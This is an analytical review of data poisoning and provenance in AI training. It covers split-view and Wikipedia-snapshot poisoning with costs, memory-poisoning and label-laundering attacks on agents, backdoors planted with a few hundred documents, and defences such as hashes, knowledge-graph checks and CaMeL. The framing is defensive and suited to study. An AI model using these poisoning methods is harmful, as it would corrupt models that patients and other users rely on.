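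*AuthRank* (2025) proposes rating sources of cybersecurity reports by how much other sources support them, using a method like PageRank. The field needs such ratings because reports of completely new threats are hard to check. But fake pages can raise a PageRank score, as in Tang's three-page example, so the proposed method also needs protection against Sybils.

Outside ratings have limits too. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compares the credibility that image-reading models assign to news brands with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, but describes those ratings as disputed and focused on English-speaking countries. A single rating may also be too general. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the recent benchmark Learn2Discern allows for a source being credible on some claims and not on others. BigHospital, for instance, may be very reliable about blood tests but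 much less reliable about what patients eat.

### Checking answers against medical knowledge

Another approach is to check what a model says, regardless of its sources. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients.

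Alber and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical concepts, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". Software breaks an answer into statements of this form and looks for each one in the graph. If a poisoned model recommended a drug for a disease and the graph contained no such link, the software could flag the answer.

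The check does not require knowing who planted the false information, and it could also catch a model's ordinary mistakes. Because it examines each answer as the model produces it, it could catch a backdoor when someone uses the trigger.

Checking an answer against a knowledge graph can only test the kinds of relationship in the graph. If the graph lists treatments but not doses, an answer with the right drug at ten times the safe dose will pass. An answer that leaves out a serious side effect may contain no false statement to flag. The graph also can't show whether a particular patient has diabetes. And a correct answer about a new treatment could look false until somebody updates the graph.

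The graph's editors vouch for its contents, and signing the graph would not correct their mistakes. If they rely on published research, an attacker could try to get false findings published. Carew, a clinician who reviewed the study for the newsletter JournalFeed, worries about predatory journals, which publish papers with little or no proper review. Carew also calls for studies that compare tools for checking medical answers.

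### Untrusted text on trusted platforms

Most source ratings apply to a whole website or channel, but the site's owner may not have written everything on it. A newspaper publishes readers' comments, and BigHospital's portal may store messages from patients. Lu and Zhang list platforms with user-written content among the places where an attacker could plant articles.

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* describes ranking pages by who controls publication, with editorial pages first, commercial pages next and user-written pages last. This is more useful than rating whole domains, but a single page can contain both an article and its comments. The system would then need a label for each passage, just as an oracle's verifier has to identify which fields users can write in.

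These labels can get lost when an agent saves what it has read. Suppose an agent reads a comment on a trusted site, summarises it and stores the summary. In a later session, the text may look like the agent's own note. Aegis labels each memory with the channel it arrived through and does not let a writer claim more trust than it has. Karunanidhi's experiments assume that these labels are correct, but Karunanidhi cites work by Louck on three ways an attacker could get around them:

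- The agent summarises untrusted text, and the system treats the summary as trusted.
- A trusted tool repeats the text, which then appears to come from the tool.
- The attacker plants several documents that seem to confirm one another.

Louck's solution is to record a text's origin when the system first stores it, keep that label through every later summary, and raise the text's trust level only after proper corroboration. Karunanidhi says that Louck reports no successful attacks against this design and no loss of legitimate use. An attacker may not need a website, since MINJA, another attack that Karunanidhi cites, leads an agent to store malicious records just by sending it ordinary queries.

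Allen and colleagues argue that safeguards inside the model will not be enough as agents gain more access to other systems. One alternative, CaMeL, separates the agent's instructions from the data it reads, so that untrusted text cannot change which actions the program takes. This could stop a planted comment from triggering a payment, but it would not stop an agent from repeating a false statement that Alice has no penicillin allergy, because that statement contains no instruction.

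## Audits of real datasets and their provenance records

Most experiments with source labels assume that the labels are complete and correct, but developers who use public datasets can't rely on that. Researchers who checked these datasets found web addresses that a stranger could take over for a few dollars, and collections whose original sources nobody had recorded.

### Buying part of a dataset

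Most research on poisoning assumes that an attacker can get bad data into a dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested this assumption on ten image datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). The publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, each with a caption or a person's name, and users download the images themselves, often years later. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can register it and serve different images from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different content.

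They looked up every domain from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale. The table lists five of the ten datasets. The number of images is calculated from the published percentages.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 (approximate minimum) | Downloads a month (minimum) |
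|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 190 | 15 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 2,600 | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 200,000 | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 750,000 | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 230,000 | 7 |

Older datasets tend to have a larger share of expired domains, but newer ones are so big that an attacker can control far more images for the same money. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year.

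Carlini and colleagues showed that replacing 1,000 images can be enough for an attack. They replaced the images in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones from domains that an attacker could have bought for a total of $1,000. The attacker in this scenario cannot change the captions, so the researchers picked images whose captions already contained the label they wanted. They then trained a model that matches pictures with text, and it gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of attempts. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter classify a harmless picture as indecent and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

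To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, they bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The logs don't record how many of these downloads were used to train a model.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs of a real attack, meaning domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M. It belonged to a domain speculator and returned advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but the evidence there is weaker because about 183 million of its images had changed noticeably since release, and they could inspect only a few thousand of the domains involved. A careful attacker could easily have gone unnoticed among so many ordinary changes.

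### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

An attacker can also poison a website without owning it. Wikipedia's editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on snapshots, which keep whatever each page contained at the moment of copying. English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would copy a given article.

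The attacker has to edit shortly before the snapshot captures the article, because an earlier edit may be undone first. In 18 months of editing history, about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the snapshot, so an attacker who edited every article once would poison 6.5% of the encyclopaedia.

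The researchers don't expect anyone to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. For ethical reasons they made no edits, so the estimate is untested. But an attacker needs far fewer articles. At the same 6.5% success rate, about 3,800 edits would place 250 poisoned articles, the number that planted a simple backdoor in the pretraining experiments.

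Carlini and colleagues examined 35 other Wikipedias and estimated a higher poisoning rate than for English in 22 of them, with one reaching 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots, and models for their languages rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

### What hashes and delays would prevent

Carlini and colleagues recommend hashes as the defence against split-view poisoning. The publisher adds each image's hash to the list, and the user's software discards any image that no longer matches its hash. This stops the attack completely if the publisher computed the hashes before the attacker took over the domain, which is not always a safe assumption. COYO-700M took almost a year to compile, and on the day it came out, attackers could already have bought domains holding 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

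The main drawback of checking images against their original hashes is lost data. When a website resizes or recompresses an image, its hash changes, even if a person would see no difference. Carlini and colleagues used the original files from Conceptual Captions 3M to measure this loss. Of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard more than 60% of the images still online. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes, would keep more of them. But it would offer little protection, because researchers have shown that attackers can alter an image without changing its perceptual hash.

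The publishers of six of the ten datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But hashes help only if people check them. Two older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still came without hashes.

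The simplest change for Wikipedia would be to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take an average of 2.5 hours to remove vandalism, so an attacker who couldn't predict the order would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time. A more thorough option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut surviving vandalism by a factor of five. The delay would not remove false statements that editors believe. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report a change to the snapshots.

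None of this is easy to apply to a general web crawl, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor to correct it.

### Missing and incorrect licences

A developer may also want to know who made a file and who may use it. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked how well public records provide this information. They traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 popular collections. Working with legal experts, they compared the licences listed on three hosting sites with those the datasets' creators had chosen. They also searched about 500 academic papers for the sources of the text.

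| Hosting site | No licence listed | Category matches the audit's | Too permissive, by the audit's count | Too permissive, leaving out missing licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% | 9% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% | 16% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% | 2% |

The last column is calculated from the audit's counts. It differs so much from the previous column because Mahari and colleagues count a missing licence as too permissive when the true licence restricts commercial use. Most of the errors were therefore missing licences rather than incorrect ones. Where a site did list a licence that was too permissive, the uploader had often confused the project's code licence with its data licence.

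Tracing the licences by hand reduced the share of datasets without one to 31%. Only 12% of datasets from 2023 lacked a licence, compared with at least half of those from before 2022.

Records of sources were also incomplete. Developers often combine existing datasets into larger ones and cite only the papers that introduced the existing datasets. After several rounds, the record of the original sources may be lost. Wikipedia was the most common source, used in about 15% of the datasets, and 7% of the datasets drew on web pages that the dataset creators did not identify.

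In the Initiative's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced 3,916 text, speech and video datasets to their sources and compared each dataset's licence with the sources' terms. Datasets containing 79% of the text, 55% of the hours of speech and 65% of the hours of video had licences that allowed commercial use or did not mention it, although at least one source restricted it. For text, the restriction often came from a company such as OpenAI, whose model had generated some of the data and whose terms forbid using its output to build competing models. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether such terms are enforceable. They also found no licence or statement of intended use for 19% of text datasets, 14% of speech datasets and 36% of video datasets.

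Other developers used these records to select datasets for *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text. They chose datasets in English or code that had open licences, came from recognised public-domain sources and contained no machine-generated text.

### Why a licence record can miss poison

A document can have the right licence and source and still be poisoned. When an attacker buys an expired domain, the addresses and licences listed in the dataset stay the same. When a vandal edits a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot, "wikipedia.org" is still the correct source for the altered text.

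The Initiative's records also describe whole datasets, whereas an attack may involve 250 documents out of millions. The "creators" field names the organisations that released a dataset, not the people who wrote what is in it. The date is when the creators published their work, so it can't show whether they downloaded a page before or after its domain changed owners. A developer investigating poisoning would want the address, download time and hash of every document, and some indication of who could edit the page.

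After an attack, the existing records can still show which collections include the corrupt source. They also show which datasets contain machine-generated text, which can pass on traits through subliminal learning. However, they don't always identify the exact model that wrote the text. Longpre and colleagues found that the most common entry, for 15% of the synthetic datasets they examined, was ChatGPT with no version given.

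Detailed records are more important because of how developers collect data. According to Longpre and colleagues, about 70% of the speech and video in these datasets came from YouTube, where anyone can upload. The amount of machine-generated text rose from less than 0.1% of the amount of encyclopaedia text in 2020 to 10% in 2024.

### Signed photographs

C2PA's signed manifests are more detailed than most dataset records because each file has its own record of origin. A camera that signs its pictures could in principle give developers images of known origin. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced a Z6III camera update that added such a feature, the Nikon Authenticity Service.

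Within about a week, a photographer called Adam Horshack had found a way around it. *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* (heise online) reports that he used the camera's multiple-exposure function, which merges several shots into one. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), a user could combine a signed photograph with an unsigned one and get a single picture with valid credentials. The camera itself signed the false image, so nobody had to steal a signing key.

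Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. Later that month it stopped issuing certificates and said it would revoke all those already issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Honest photographers lost their certificates too. Revocation works only if the software checking a picture looks for revoked certificates, and heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reports that other checking websites went on accepting the forged images. A developer who collects signed pictures would have to repeat the check before each training run, and could do nothing about models already trained.

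Horshack demonstrated a flaw, and it is not known whether anyone used it to deceive people. Nikon can repair the software, but someone could still photograph a fake picture on a screen, and even a camera that works perfectly would sign that photo.

Suppose MediModels trains a model to recognise skin cancer and accepts only signed photographs from patients' phones. An attacker could generate 250 images of skin, display each on a screen and photograph it. At one a minute, this would take just over four hours. The phone could record the distance to every part of the scene, which would often expose a flat screen, but a close-up of skin is fairly flat too. Banning pictures of screens would not work for every kind of medical image, because a doctor may have a good reason to photograph an X-ray on a monitor. It is hard to know how common the trick is, because a successful fake looks like any other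 signed photograph.

### What the Pravda network shows

A network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda is the best-known case of an apparent attempt to influence chatbots through the text they draw on. There is strong evidence that the network publishes pro-Russian material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, with no original content.

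The network's purpose is less certain. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, argued in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". Few people visit the sites, which is one reason to think so. The Decoder reports that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article by the group's own researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, refers only to a "potential intent".

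There is also evidence that chatbots cite the network, but studies disagree about how often. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, questioned ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread and reported that some of the chatbots cited the network's pages. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab also reported such citations.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. They put 13 questions on Kremlin-linked themes to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to UTS (2025), a University of Technology Sydney article summarising the study, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. One question, taken from NewsGuard's tests, was whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. None of the answers to it referred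 to Pravda sites.

The two results may be compatible. NewsGuard chose stories because the network had spread them, so it was testing chatbots where they were most likely to fail. Riddle Russia points out that NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its method, whereas Alyukov and colleagues published theirs in detail. But they used only 13 questions and describe their own study as small-scale.

They attribute this to data voids, subjects on which chatbots can find little besides these sites. Deliberate manipulation is still possible, since a propagandist can look for subjects that reliable outlets ignore and write about those. But if the cause is a shortage of good sources, publishing reliable articles on the neglected subjects might help as much as blocking bad sites.

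Neither study shows that the network's pages affected a model's training, because a chatbot that searches the web can cite pages published after its training ended. To test for that effect, researchers would have to turn off search and compare models trained with and without the pages. Only a developer could easily do that for a leading chatbot. An outsider could at least check whether public web crawls include the pages and how many pass common filters.

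A plain record of origin would help here. If a developer has stored the web address of every document, it can remove all the known Pravda sites in one step. That works until the network registers new domains or other sites copy its articles. A system that looks for agreement between sources should also treat the whole network as a single source.

### Campaigns to spoil training data

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement whose members say openly that they want to poison AI and make future models less useful. Some propose flooding the web with misleading machine-generated text, and others discuss uploading corrupted information. Many object to companies training on creative work without permission. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to make their pictures harder for AI systems to learn from, through changes that people hardly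 notice.

These plans and tools are evidence of intent and, in Nightshade's case, of publication as well. TechRadar reports no measured effect on any commercial model and notes that companies filter their data before training. Most of this effort will probably achieve little, because unrelated falsehoods do not combine to create a backdoor. A small group that agreed on one trigger and one response would be more dangerous than a large group posting nonsense.

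The person who poisons an image with Nightshade is often its rightful source. An artist can truthfully sign a treated painting, and it will pass every check of its integrity and origin. Licence records could be more useful than signatures here. Artists who use Nightshade generally don't want companies to train on their work, so a developer that used only pictures it had permission to use would avoid most of the treated ones, though not those from somebody who granted permission in order to do harm.

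### Private training data

Outsiders can audit only the data they can access. Longpre and colleagues limited their work to public datasets and say they had little information on how often developers use each one. Mahari and colleagues list models from OpenAI, Google and Meta among those whose makers did not disclose their training sources. Companies that buy a finished model often don't know what data it was trained on either. Reese and colleagues say this is why their research programme concentrated on testing models after training instead of searching the data for poison.

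We can't infer the error rates of private datasets from those of public ones. A leading developer may keep much better records. It can afford to store a copy of everything it downloads, and reusing that copy would protect it from anyone who later buys a domain and changes its content. But it may train on licensed archives, users' conversations and output from its own models, and audits of public datasets cover none of these. Public and private data also overlap, so a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot could reach both.

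Developers could let outsiders check training data for known poison without publishing the data itself. If a developer released a hash of every document it trained on, anyone who found a poisoned page could hash it and look for a match. This method would miss copies that differ by even one character. It would also let people test whether the developer had used a particular copyrighted article, which the developer may not want to reveal.

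## How oracles and paid contributors have behaved in practice

Blockchain finance has the longest record of attacks on oracles. Its programs release money automatically, so an attacker can profit from a misleading input within minutes, and investigators can usually reconstruct the transactions from a public ledger. People paid to write or label data have less to gain from each false answer, but a developer may depend on thousands of these contributors.

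### Mango Markets: a faithful report of a manipulated price

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency trading platform that let users borrow against the value of their holdings. In October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg withdrew about $116 million from it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's civil *Complaint* (2023) describes how he allegedly did it.

He used perpetual futures on MNGO, Mango's own token. These are bets on a price, with no end date. When the price rises, the buyer gains and the seller loses the same amount. Mango's oracle calculated MNGO's price from trading on three other exchanges.

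1. Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts and put about $5 million into each.
2. Account B sold account A futures on 488 million MNGO at $0.0382 each. Only about 500 million tokens were in circulation.
3. Over about 20 minutes, he bought more than 4.5 million MNGO, mostly on the three exchanges that the oracle read.
4. The oracle passed on the higher price, and the futures rose to as much as $0.54.
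5. Account A borrowed about $116 million against its gain, in 19 transactions, and withdrew the money.

The gains and losses in this table are calculated from the prices in the complaint.

| Moment | Price of the futures | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0.0382 | $0 | $0 |
| Peak | $0.54 | gain of $245 million | loss of $245 million |
| After he stopped buying | about $0.02 | loss of $9 million | gain of $9 million |

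One account's gain always equalled the other's loss, so Eisenberg had made no net profit on the futures. But he could borrow against account A's gain while it lasted, and Mango had only the deposit in account B to cover the matching loss. He withdrew more than all the other users' assets combined, which came to about $104 million.

Moving the price cost far less. Even at $0.91, the highest price on any exchange that day, 4.5 million tokens would have cost about $4.1 million. On the one exchange where the complaint lists his orders, he made three purchases for about $26,000 in total, starting at $0.04 a token. Just over a minute after the first, he bought 25 tokens at $0.455 each, about $11 in total.

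In this account, the exchanges reported prices at which people had really traded, and the oracle passed them on without anyone hacking it or forging a message. A proof of origin and a signature from each exchange would have been valid. Taking the median would not have helped either, because Eisenberg bought on all three exchanges, according to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2023), which also sued him. The CFTC says the oracle's price rose more than 13-fold in 30 minutes.

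Mango mistakenly used the price of a small trade to value a huge position. The oracle correctly reported MNGO's last trade price, but a lender needs to know how much it would get if it had to sell the collateral. Nobody could have sold 488 million tokens at $0.54 in a market where trading a few million had moved the price so far.

### Defences against manipulated prices

A lender can use an average over time instead of the latest price. Suppose MNGO had stood at $0.54 for a full 30 minutes and at $0.0382 for the rest of the day. The 24-hour average would have been about $0.049, and account A's gain would have been about $5 million instead of $245 million. Holding a Wikipedia snapshot for a day works similarly, because it gives a brief manipulation time to disappear. But if a token really loses half its value, a 24-hour average falls by only about 1% in the first half hour, and borrowers can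 exploit the outdated price. A lender could also limit loans against any token to what the market could absorb.

*A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) traces many such attacks to the contract that uses the price. It lists four weaknesses: failing to validate incoming prices, unsafe calls to the oracle, uncontrolled calls between contracts, and faulty ways of reading prices from automated market makers.

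An automated market maker is a program that holds two currencies and sets the price from the amounts it has. A common type keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If it holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000, the price is $1 per token. If someone then sells it 500 tokens, it holds 1,500 tokens and $667, and the price drops to $0.44. A contract that reads the price at that moment gets a figure 55.56% too low, even though the market maker worked as designed.

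Xiong and colleagues report that their defence cut the price deviation in an attack from 55.56% to less than 5%. The defence includes a trusted execution environment (TEE) at the data source to guarantee that the data is authentic. A TEE could not have detected the Mango manipulation, because the prices it fetched would have been the exchanges' real prices. Protecting against that kind of attack requires checks on the price itself.

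### What the courts made of it

Eisenberg did not deny the trades. In a public statement quoted by the SEC, he said his team had used the protocol as designed and called its actions "legal open market actions". He was convicted on fraud charges at trial, but Judge Arun Subramanian later threw out the conviction. MLex's *US appeals judge's acquittal of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Eisenberg* reports that prosecutors filed a notice of appeal.

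The judge's reasoning matters to anyone who accepts data from strangers. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he found no evidence that Mango required users to promise repayment. The platform had no terms of service, only a button labelled "borrow", and he saw no evidence that pressing it created an obligation.

A data marketplace that pays for every upload its software accepts could face a similar argument. If MediModels wants to hold suppliers responsible, its contract should make them state that their records describe real patients and contain nothing meant to manipulate a model, because a signature proves who sent a file but doesn't establish what the sender promised about it.

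### Deciding facts by token vote

Some questions can't be answered from a price feed or official database. Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, settles unclear cases through an oracle called UMA. Anyone can propose an answer by depositing a $750 bond, and anyone can challenge that answer (CoinDesk, 2025). If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote. UMA is an "optimistic" oracle because it accepts an answer unless somebody objects.

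In March 2025, token holders voted on how to settle a $7 million Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal proposed by US President Donald Trump. The result was "yes", although no deal had been confirmed. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* repeats a claim by the news outlet Wu Blockchain that one holder cast 5 million tokens from three wallets, about 25% of the votes.

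If that figure is right, the holder had great influence but not control. For "yes" to win, it also needed at least a third of the roughly 15 million tokens held by other voters. Those who voted "yes" may have had bets of their own, misread the question or followed the largest voter. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* treats the case as deliberate manipulation, but the reported vote share doesn't establish the motive.

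Polymarket accepted that the market had settled too soon, according to CoinDesk. But it stood by the voting process, denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds.

Splitting tokens among three wallets gave the holder no extra votes, so this system resists Sybil attacks. Its weakness is that people can buy influence, and voters can also bet on the question. The $750 bond is a weak deterrent too. Someone who pays $10,000 for 100,000 "yes" shares at 10 cents each profits by $90,000 if "yes" wins and each share pays $1. Even if a false proposal were certain to fail, the stake condition would require a bond of more than $90,000. The system therefore depends on challengers and on the honesty of the final vote.

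Low turnout can make the concentration of voting power worse. In Mango's token votes, about five to ten addresses typically took part, according to the SEC. After the 2022 withdrawal, members of a council that controlled the platform's software negotiated a deal in which Eisenberg would return some of the money in exchange for token holders giving up their claims and not pursuing a criminal investigation. The vote was nearly unanimous, with 9.46% of the tokens in favour and 0.33% against, but two council members who had joined the negotiations cast 53% of all the votes.

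A vote can also be hard to decide when no one is manipulating it. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether Polymarket would launch its US platform before the end of the year. In November, the company opened the platform to a small group of testers. Traders agreed that this had happened but not on whether it meant the platform was "live", and the question went to a blockchain vote in December.

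Data labelling has the same problem. If MediModels asks clinicians to mark "serious" side effects without defining the word, the clinicians may disagree for good reasons. A majority vote then records one reading of the instructions as correct, and a reputation system may penalise competent people who read them differently. Writing clearer instructions would help more than requiring contributors to stake more.

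### People paid to write and label

A developer who pays for human writing usually wants a person's own work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) tested whether workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote their own answers. The researchers asked 44 workers to shorten summaries of medical papers. They then trained a classifier to distinguish human from machine-written text and recorded keystrokes to see whether workers had typed or pasted their answers. The researchers estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

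With only 44 workers, chance alone could put the estimate about 14 percentage points above or below a true share of 40%. The task also suited language models unusually well, so the estimate doesn't apply to every kind of labelling.

In a later experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a model when they had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. But summaries from workers who had been asked not to use a model contained fewer of the important details. Model use made the answers good but similar to one another.

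Both estimates are from the early years of these tools, so they are a poor guide to how common the practice is now. But workers have a clear financial incentive to use a model. A worker who earns $1 for a summary that takes 15 minutes makes $4 an hour, and would make $30 an hour if a model cut the work to two minutes.

These workers may not be trying to deceive anyone about medicine, and their summaries may be accurate. But a record that describes the text as human writing would be false, even if the worker's account and signature were genuine. A developer might then unknowingly train a model on another model's output, which could pass on unwanted traits through subliminal learning.

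Shared use of a model also undermines checks based on agreement. Suppose 30% of labellers use the same model, and MediModels takes the majority answer of three labellers chosen at random. For about 22% of items, at least two of the three will be using the model, so its answer will win whatever the third labeller says. Peer prediction would reward the two for agreeing, because it can't detect whether they agree from knowledge or from using the same model.

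A labelling firm is an intermediary between the developer and the person doing the work. The firm can sign a statement that a qualified radiologist labelled a set of scans, but MediModels still needs to know how the firm checked the qualification and whether the same person used the account afterwards. One way to test the labeller is to mix in scans with known answers. On 20 scans with two possible answers each, someone who guesses has a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 right, while a radiologist with 90% accuracy has a 96% chance.

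That would expose most people with no relevant skill, but not an unqualified worker with a good image-reading model or a real radiologist who mislabels only scans that contain a trigger. MediModels could hold live interviews or supervised sessions to catch the unqualified worker. To catch the radiologist, it would need independent labels on scans that the radiologist could not recognise as tests.

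### Networks that pay for data in tokens

Some blockchain projects pay many contributors in the projects' own tokens. Hivemapper pays drivers for street images from dashboard cameras. Grass pays people to let it collect web data through their internet connections, and Vana lets people contribute personal data to shared pools. The three reward different things, so each invites a different kind of cheating. The table shows what each reward's design implies.

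| What the contributor supplies | An easy way to cheat | A check that could expose it | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street images | Submit old footage or a false location | Compare it with other drivers' recent images of the same street | Errors on streets that only one person has driven |
| An internet connection for collecting web pages | Run many accounts, or alter pages on the way | Fetch the same page through unrelated connections | False statements on the original page |
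| Personal data | Invent records or edit real ones | Use an oracle to prove which website they came from | False entries that the website itself accepted |

Street images are the easiest to verify because a second driver can photograph the same street the next day, and a map company can send somebody if two contributors disagree. Personal data is the hardest because often nobody else has a copy. The reliability of web data depends less on whether contributors are honest than on which pages the network collects, and collecting through more connections doesn't make a page's author more reliable.

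Figures such as kilometres driven, gigabytes collected or accounts opened measure supply, and a token reward can increase all of them without improving the data. An outsider could provide better evidence by checking a random sample against an independent source and publishing the error rate. For training data, the outsider could also submit known fake contributions and count how many the network accepts and pays for.

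Allen and colleagues say that mainstream AI has yet to adopt the crypto community's proposals for decentralised governance and infrastructure management in any significant way. The history of networks that pay contributors in tokens is therefore better evidence about whether tokens can attract contributors than about whether the contributions make good training data.

### How far this record applies to AI training

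The Mango case lasted hours. The price collapsed once the buying stopped, the platform was short of money, and its developers shut it down the next day. Eisenberg returned about $67 million but, according to the CFTC, kept about $47 million. A backdoor in a model causes no such visible shortfall. The model can give normal answers for years until somebody uses the trigger, and nothing the attacker could return would repair it.

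Betting markets also give people a reason to look for mistakes. Everyone who bet on "no" in the Ukraine market stood to lose money from a wrong answer, so the dispute became public at once. When MediModels accepts a poisoned record, no particular person loses money that day. A developer could give people a reason to look by paying a reward to anyone who finds a false or malicious record. But they would need access to the data, which is difficult when the records are private, and suppliers might plant errors to collect the reward.

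Published failures can't provide a failure rate for oracles either. Calculating one would also require the number of prices or questions an oracle handled and an estimate of how many wrong answers nobody noticed. A hundred known failures would be 10% of a thousand questions but only 0.01% of a million. Large losses also attract more attention than small ones, and oracles that give correct answers attract almost none.

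Even a good estimate of the error rate for price feeds would not transfer directly to training data. A lender that could limit each loss might accept an oracle that gave wrong prices 0.01% of the time. For a model developer, the same rate could be harmless if the errors were scattered, because they would not combine into a backdoor, but serious if they came from one attacker, who can create a backdoor with a few hundred documents. The developer therefore needs to know both how many failures there were and whether they were coordinated.

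## Official guidance, standards and disclosure laws

Developers can trace a coordinated attack only if they kept good records before anyone knew about it. Since 2025, security agencies and standards bodies have set out what those records should contain, and laws in the EU and California now require many developers to publish a summary of their training data. Most of these rules cover record-keeping and disclosure, and few require anyone to check that the data is sound.

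### The joint guidance of May 2025

In May 2025, three US agencies (the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA) and the national cybersecurity centres of the UK, Australia and New Zealand issued joint voluntary advice on AI data security. CISA's *AI Data Security* announces the advice, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) provides the full text. The advice is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and operators of power or water systems.

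If MediModels followed the advice, it would do the following with BigHospital's records:

1. Check them for malicious or inaccurate material as far as possible, and sign the dataset on arrival.
2. Store them in a signed, append-only database, so that nobody can change a record without leaving a trace.
3. Save every lasting change as a new entry, signed by the person who made it. This applies even to cropping an image.
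4. Check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

For datasets that consist of web addresses, the agencies recommend the hash checks at download that Carlini and colleagues proposed.

Signing each change would help against a dishonest clerk, because the log would show whose key approved it. But MediModels' log starts only when the records arrive, so the hospital would need its own log. The agencies also accept that an organisation may have to delete old material, which conflicts with an append-only database. MediModels could delete a record and keep its hash, but then it could no longer read what it had trained on.

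The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. This advice looks weaker now that Souly and colleagues have found that extra clean data barely changes the number of poisoned documents needed for a simple backdoor. The agencies also say that sudden changes in a model's performance point to an attack and slow ones to ordinary drift in the data, but a backdoor may not affect performance until somebody uses the trigger.

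Hash checks don't work for general web crawls, so the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources instead, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. The Pravda network's sites could pass such a test by copying one another. The agencies also say that an organisation without the resources to check its data properly should not use web crawls until some trust infrastructure exists.

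### Certifying that there is no known poison

The agencies also say that buyers should strongly consider requiring anyone who supplies a dataset or model to formally certify that it is free from "known compromised data". If a clerk at BigHospital has added 250 false records and nobody has noticed, the hospital can still sign this certificate truthfully. MediModels would learn only that the hospital doesn't know of any compromised data.

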